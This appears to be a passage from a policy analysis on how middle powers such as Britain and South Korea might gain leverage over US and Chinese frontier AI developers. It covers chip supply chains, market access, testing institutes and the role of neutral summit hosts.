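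On this evidence, most middle powers have little regulation to bargain with, because a developer will not give up much to avoid a duty that doesn't bind it. Schwab and colleagues also observe that these countries have already made the change Leicht recommends, since most of their rules apply to companies and agencies that use AI. The survey cannot show whether this has given them any influence.

There are two reasons not to dismiss these rules altogether. First, the survey covers only texts, and behaviour can differ from them. Japan has no binding provision in the sample, but an expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Second, Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to test their systems before release and after major updates, and other governments could copy this requirement without passing a law.

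The survey also leaves out national security law. It measures every country against categories that come partly from the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than other categories might.

### What a middle power could withhold

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four routes to more control over AI. They include aligning with a superpower and specialising, which means becoming indispensable in one segment of the supply chain instead of competing in all of them.

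Chipmaking equipment and memory are the best examples of middle-power leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials, wafers and memory chips that American AI companies cannot do without. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, come from the Netherlands, an EU member. South Korea's position in high-bandwidth memory is the strongest that any middle power holds alone.

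Using this leverage would be dangerous. American rules already cover some foreign equipment made with American technology, and Washington could respond to a refusal to supply by limiting exports of advanced processors or questioning its security commitments. Brookings therefore advises against using these supplies as a weapon and values them because they give both sides a reason for restraint. This could plausibly deter another cut-off, but a threat that a state does not intend to carry out will not persuade the United States to accept limits on its own models.

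**Energy and sites** give middle powers less leverage. A country with spare electricity and land can ask for a share of a data centre's computing power in return for hosting it, and American companies are looking for places to build. But most of the computing power in the largest known clusters is already in the United States. A foreign data centre also needs new processors every few years, and these usually require further American licences.

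The leverage from **market access** depends on the size of the market and how easily a developer can treat it separately. Schwab and colleagues describe two views. In the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and provide more paperwork where the law requires it, so one country's rules won't change the product elsewhere. In the second, the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, and making a different version for each market would cost too much. Regulators have more influence if the second view is right, but the evidence for it comes from the EU. A single middle power that refused a model would mostly deprive its own companies of it, unless several large buyers imposed the same condition.

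**Testing expertise** is useful to developers, who can learn about dangers they missed. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have created an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Britain's institute tests models companies choose to submit. Outside evaluators complain that their access is inconsistent and that they get days rather than weeks to run tests. A company that dislikes an institute's findings can submit less next time.

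Votes in international bodies can create institutions that a superpower opposes, as when the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel over American objections, but they cannot make companies share anything with those institutions. The Council of Europe's AI convention, the only binding international treaty on AI, is also limited, since the eight surveyed jurisdictions that negotiated or signed it acquired no duty specific to general-purpose models.

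American allies may also have leverage because the United States needs them in its competition with China. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they should help Washington in return for guaranteed access to frontier AI. It then asks what Britain could realistically do if the United States took the help and denied access anyway. The question is practical because the June restrictions also covered allies. The best answer is probably to make the help conditional on continued access from the start, since a country that has already given all its help has little left to bargain with.

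### Britain's testers and South Korea's chips

Britain and South Korea are both American allies that have hosted AI summits, but they have prepared for dependence in different ways. *Middle Powers in Global AI Governance* (2026), a paper for an international studies conference in June, compares the two. It finds that middle powers have become more important in AI governance, and attributes the two countries' differences to domestic preferences and to how each hedges between the major powers.

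The survey of twenty jurisdictions shows what those differences look like in law.

| | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the survey | 16 | 5 |
| Provisions on general-purpose AI | 44 | 16 |
| Binding provisions | 12 | 8 |
| Binding duties on model developers | None | Yes, above a computing threshold |
| Main asset | Testing expertise and access to models | Memory chips |

Britain has written more but requires less of developers. All its binding provisions are in two laws, on online safety and on crime, and its security institute has no statutory powers. Because the institute cannot fine companies, they have reason to cooperate with it, and it has learned a good deal about their models as a result. But its access depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government, and if it lost either, Britain would have no domestic law to compel access.

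South Korea has a law and a product, and it is also trying to reduce its dependence by paying domestic groups to build their own models. According to its science ministry, it produced eight notable models in 2025, apparently more than half of those the UN panel counted outside the United States and China. They are not as good as the best American and Chinese models, but South Korea could use them if it lost access to foreign ones.

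South Korea has more leverage than Britain, which probably knows more about what frontier models can do. South Korea is also more vulnerable, because China can punish its chip exporters and the United States can withdraw the waivers for their factories. Neither country has used its advantage to get a superpower to accept a limit on AI.

### Leverage and hosting

A state with hardly any leverage can still be a useful host. Switzerland had one document in the survey and no provisions on testing. Singapore's guidance on AI testing is entirely voluntary, yet researchers from American and Chinese institutions agreed on a detailed safety agenda there. They needed Singapore to be a competent organiser that neither side distrusted.

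Using leverage can even make a country less acceptable as a host. If South Korea threatened to withhold memory chips until Washington agreed to outside testing, it would become a party to the dispute, and American officials would have good reason to want the next meeting held elsewhere. A host that makes few demands is easier to trust, which suits the kind of summit Leicht recommends.

Incident reporting, a possible subject for the Geneva summit, illustrates how much a host could achieve just by organising. Schwab and colleagues found only three provisions in twenty jurisdictions that set both a deadline for reporting a serious AI incident and a penalty for missing it. No government had created a body to combine reports from different developers, so nobody has the job of noticing when several companies' models fail in the same way. Officials could agree on a common reporting form without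 leverage, but making developers fill it in would require either a law in the countries where the developers are based or a large enough group of customers demanding it.
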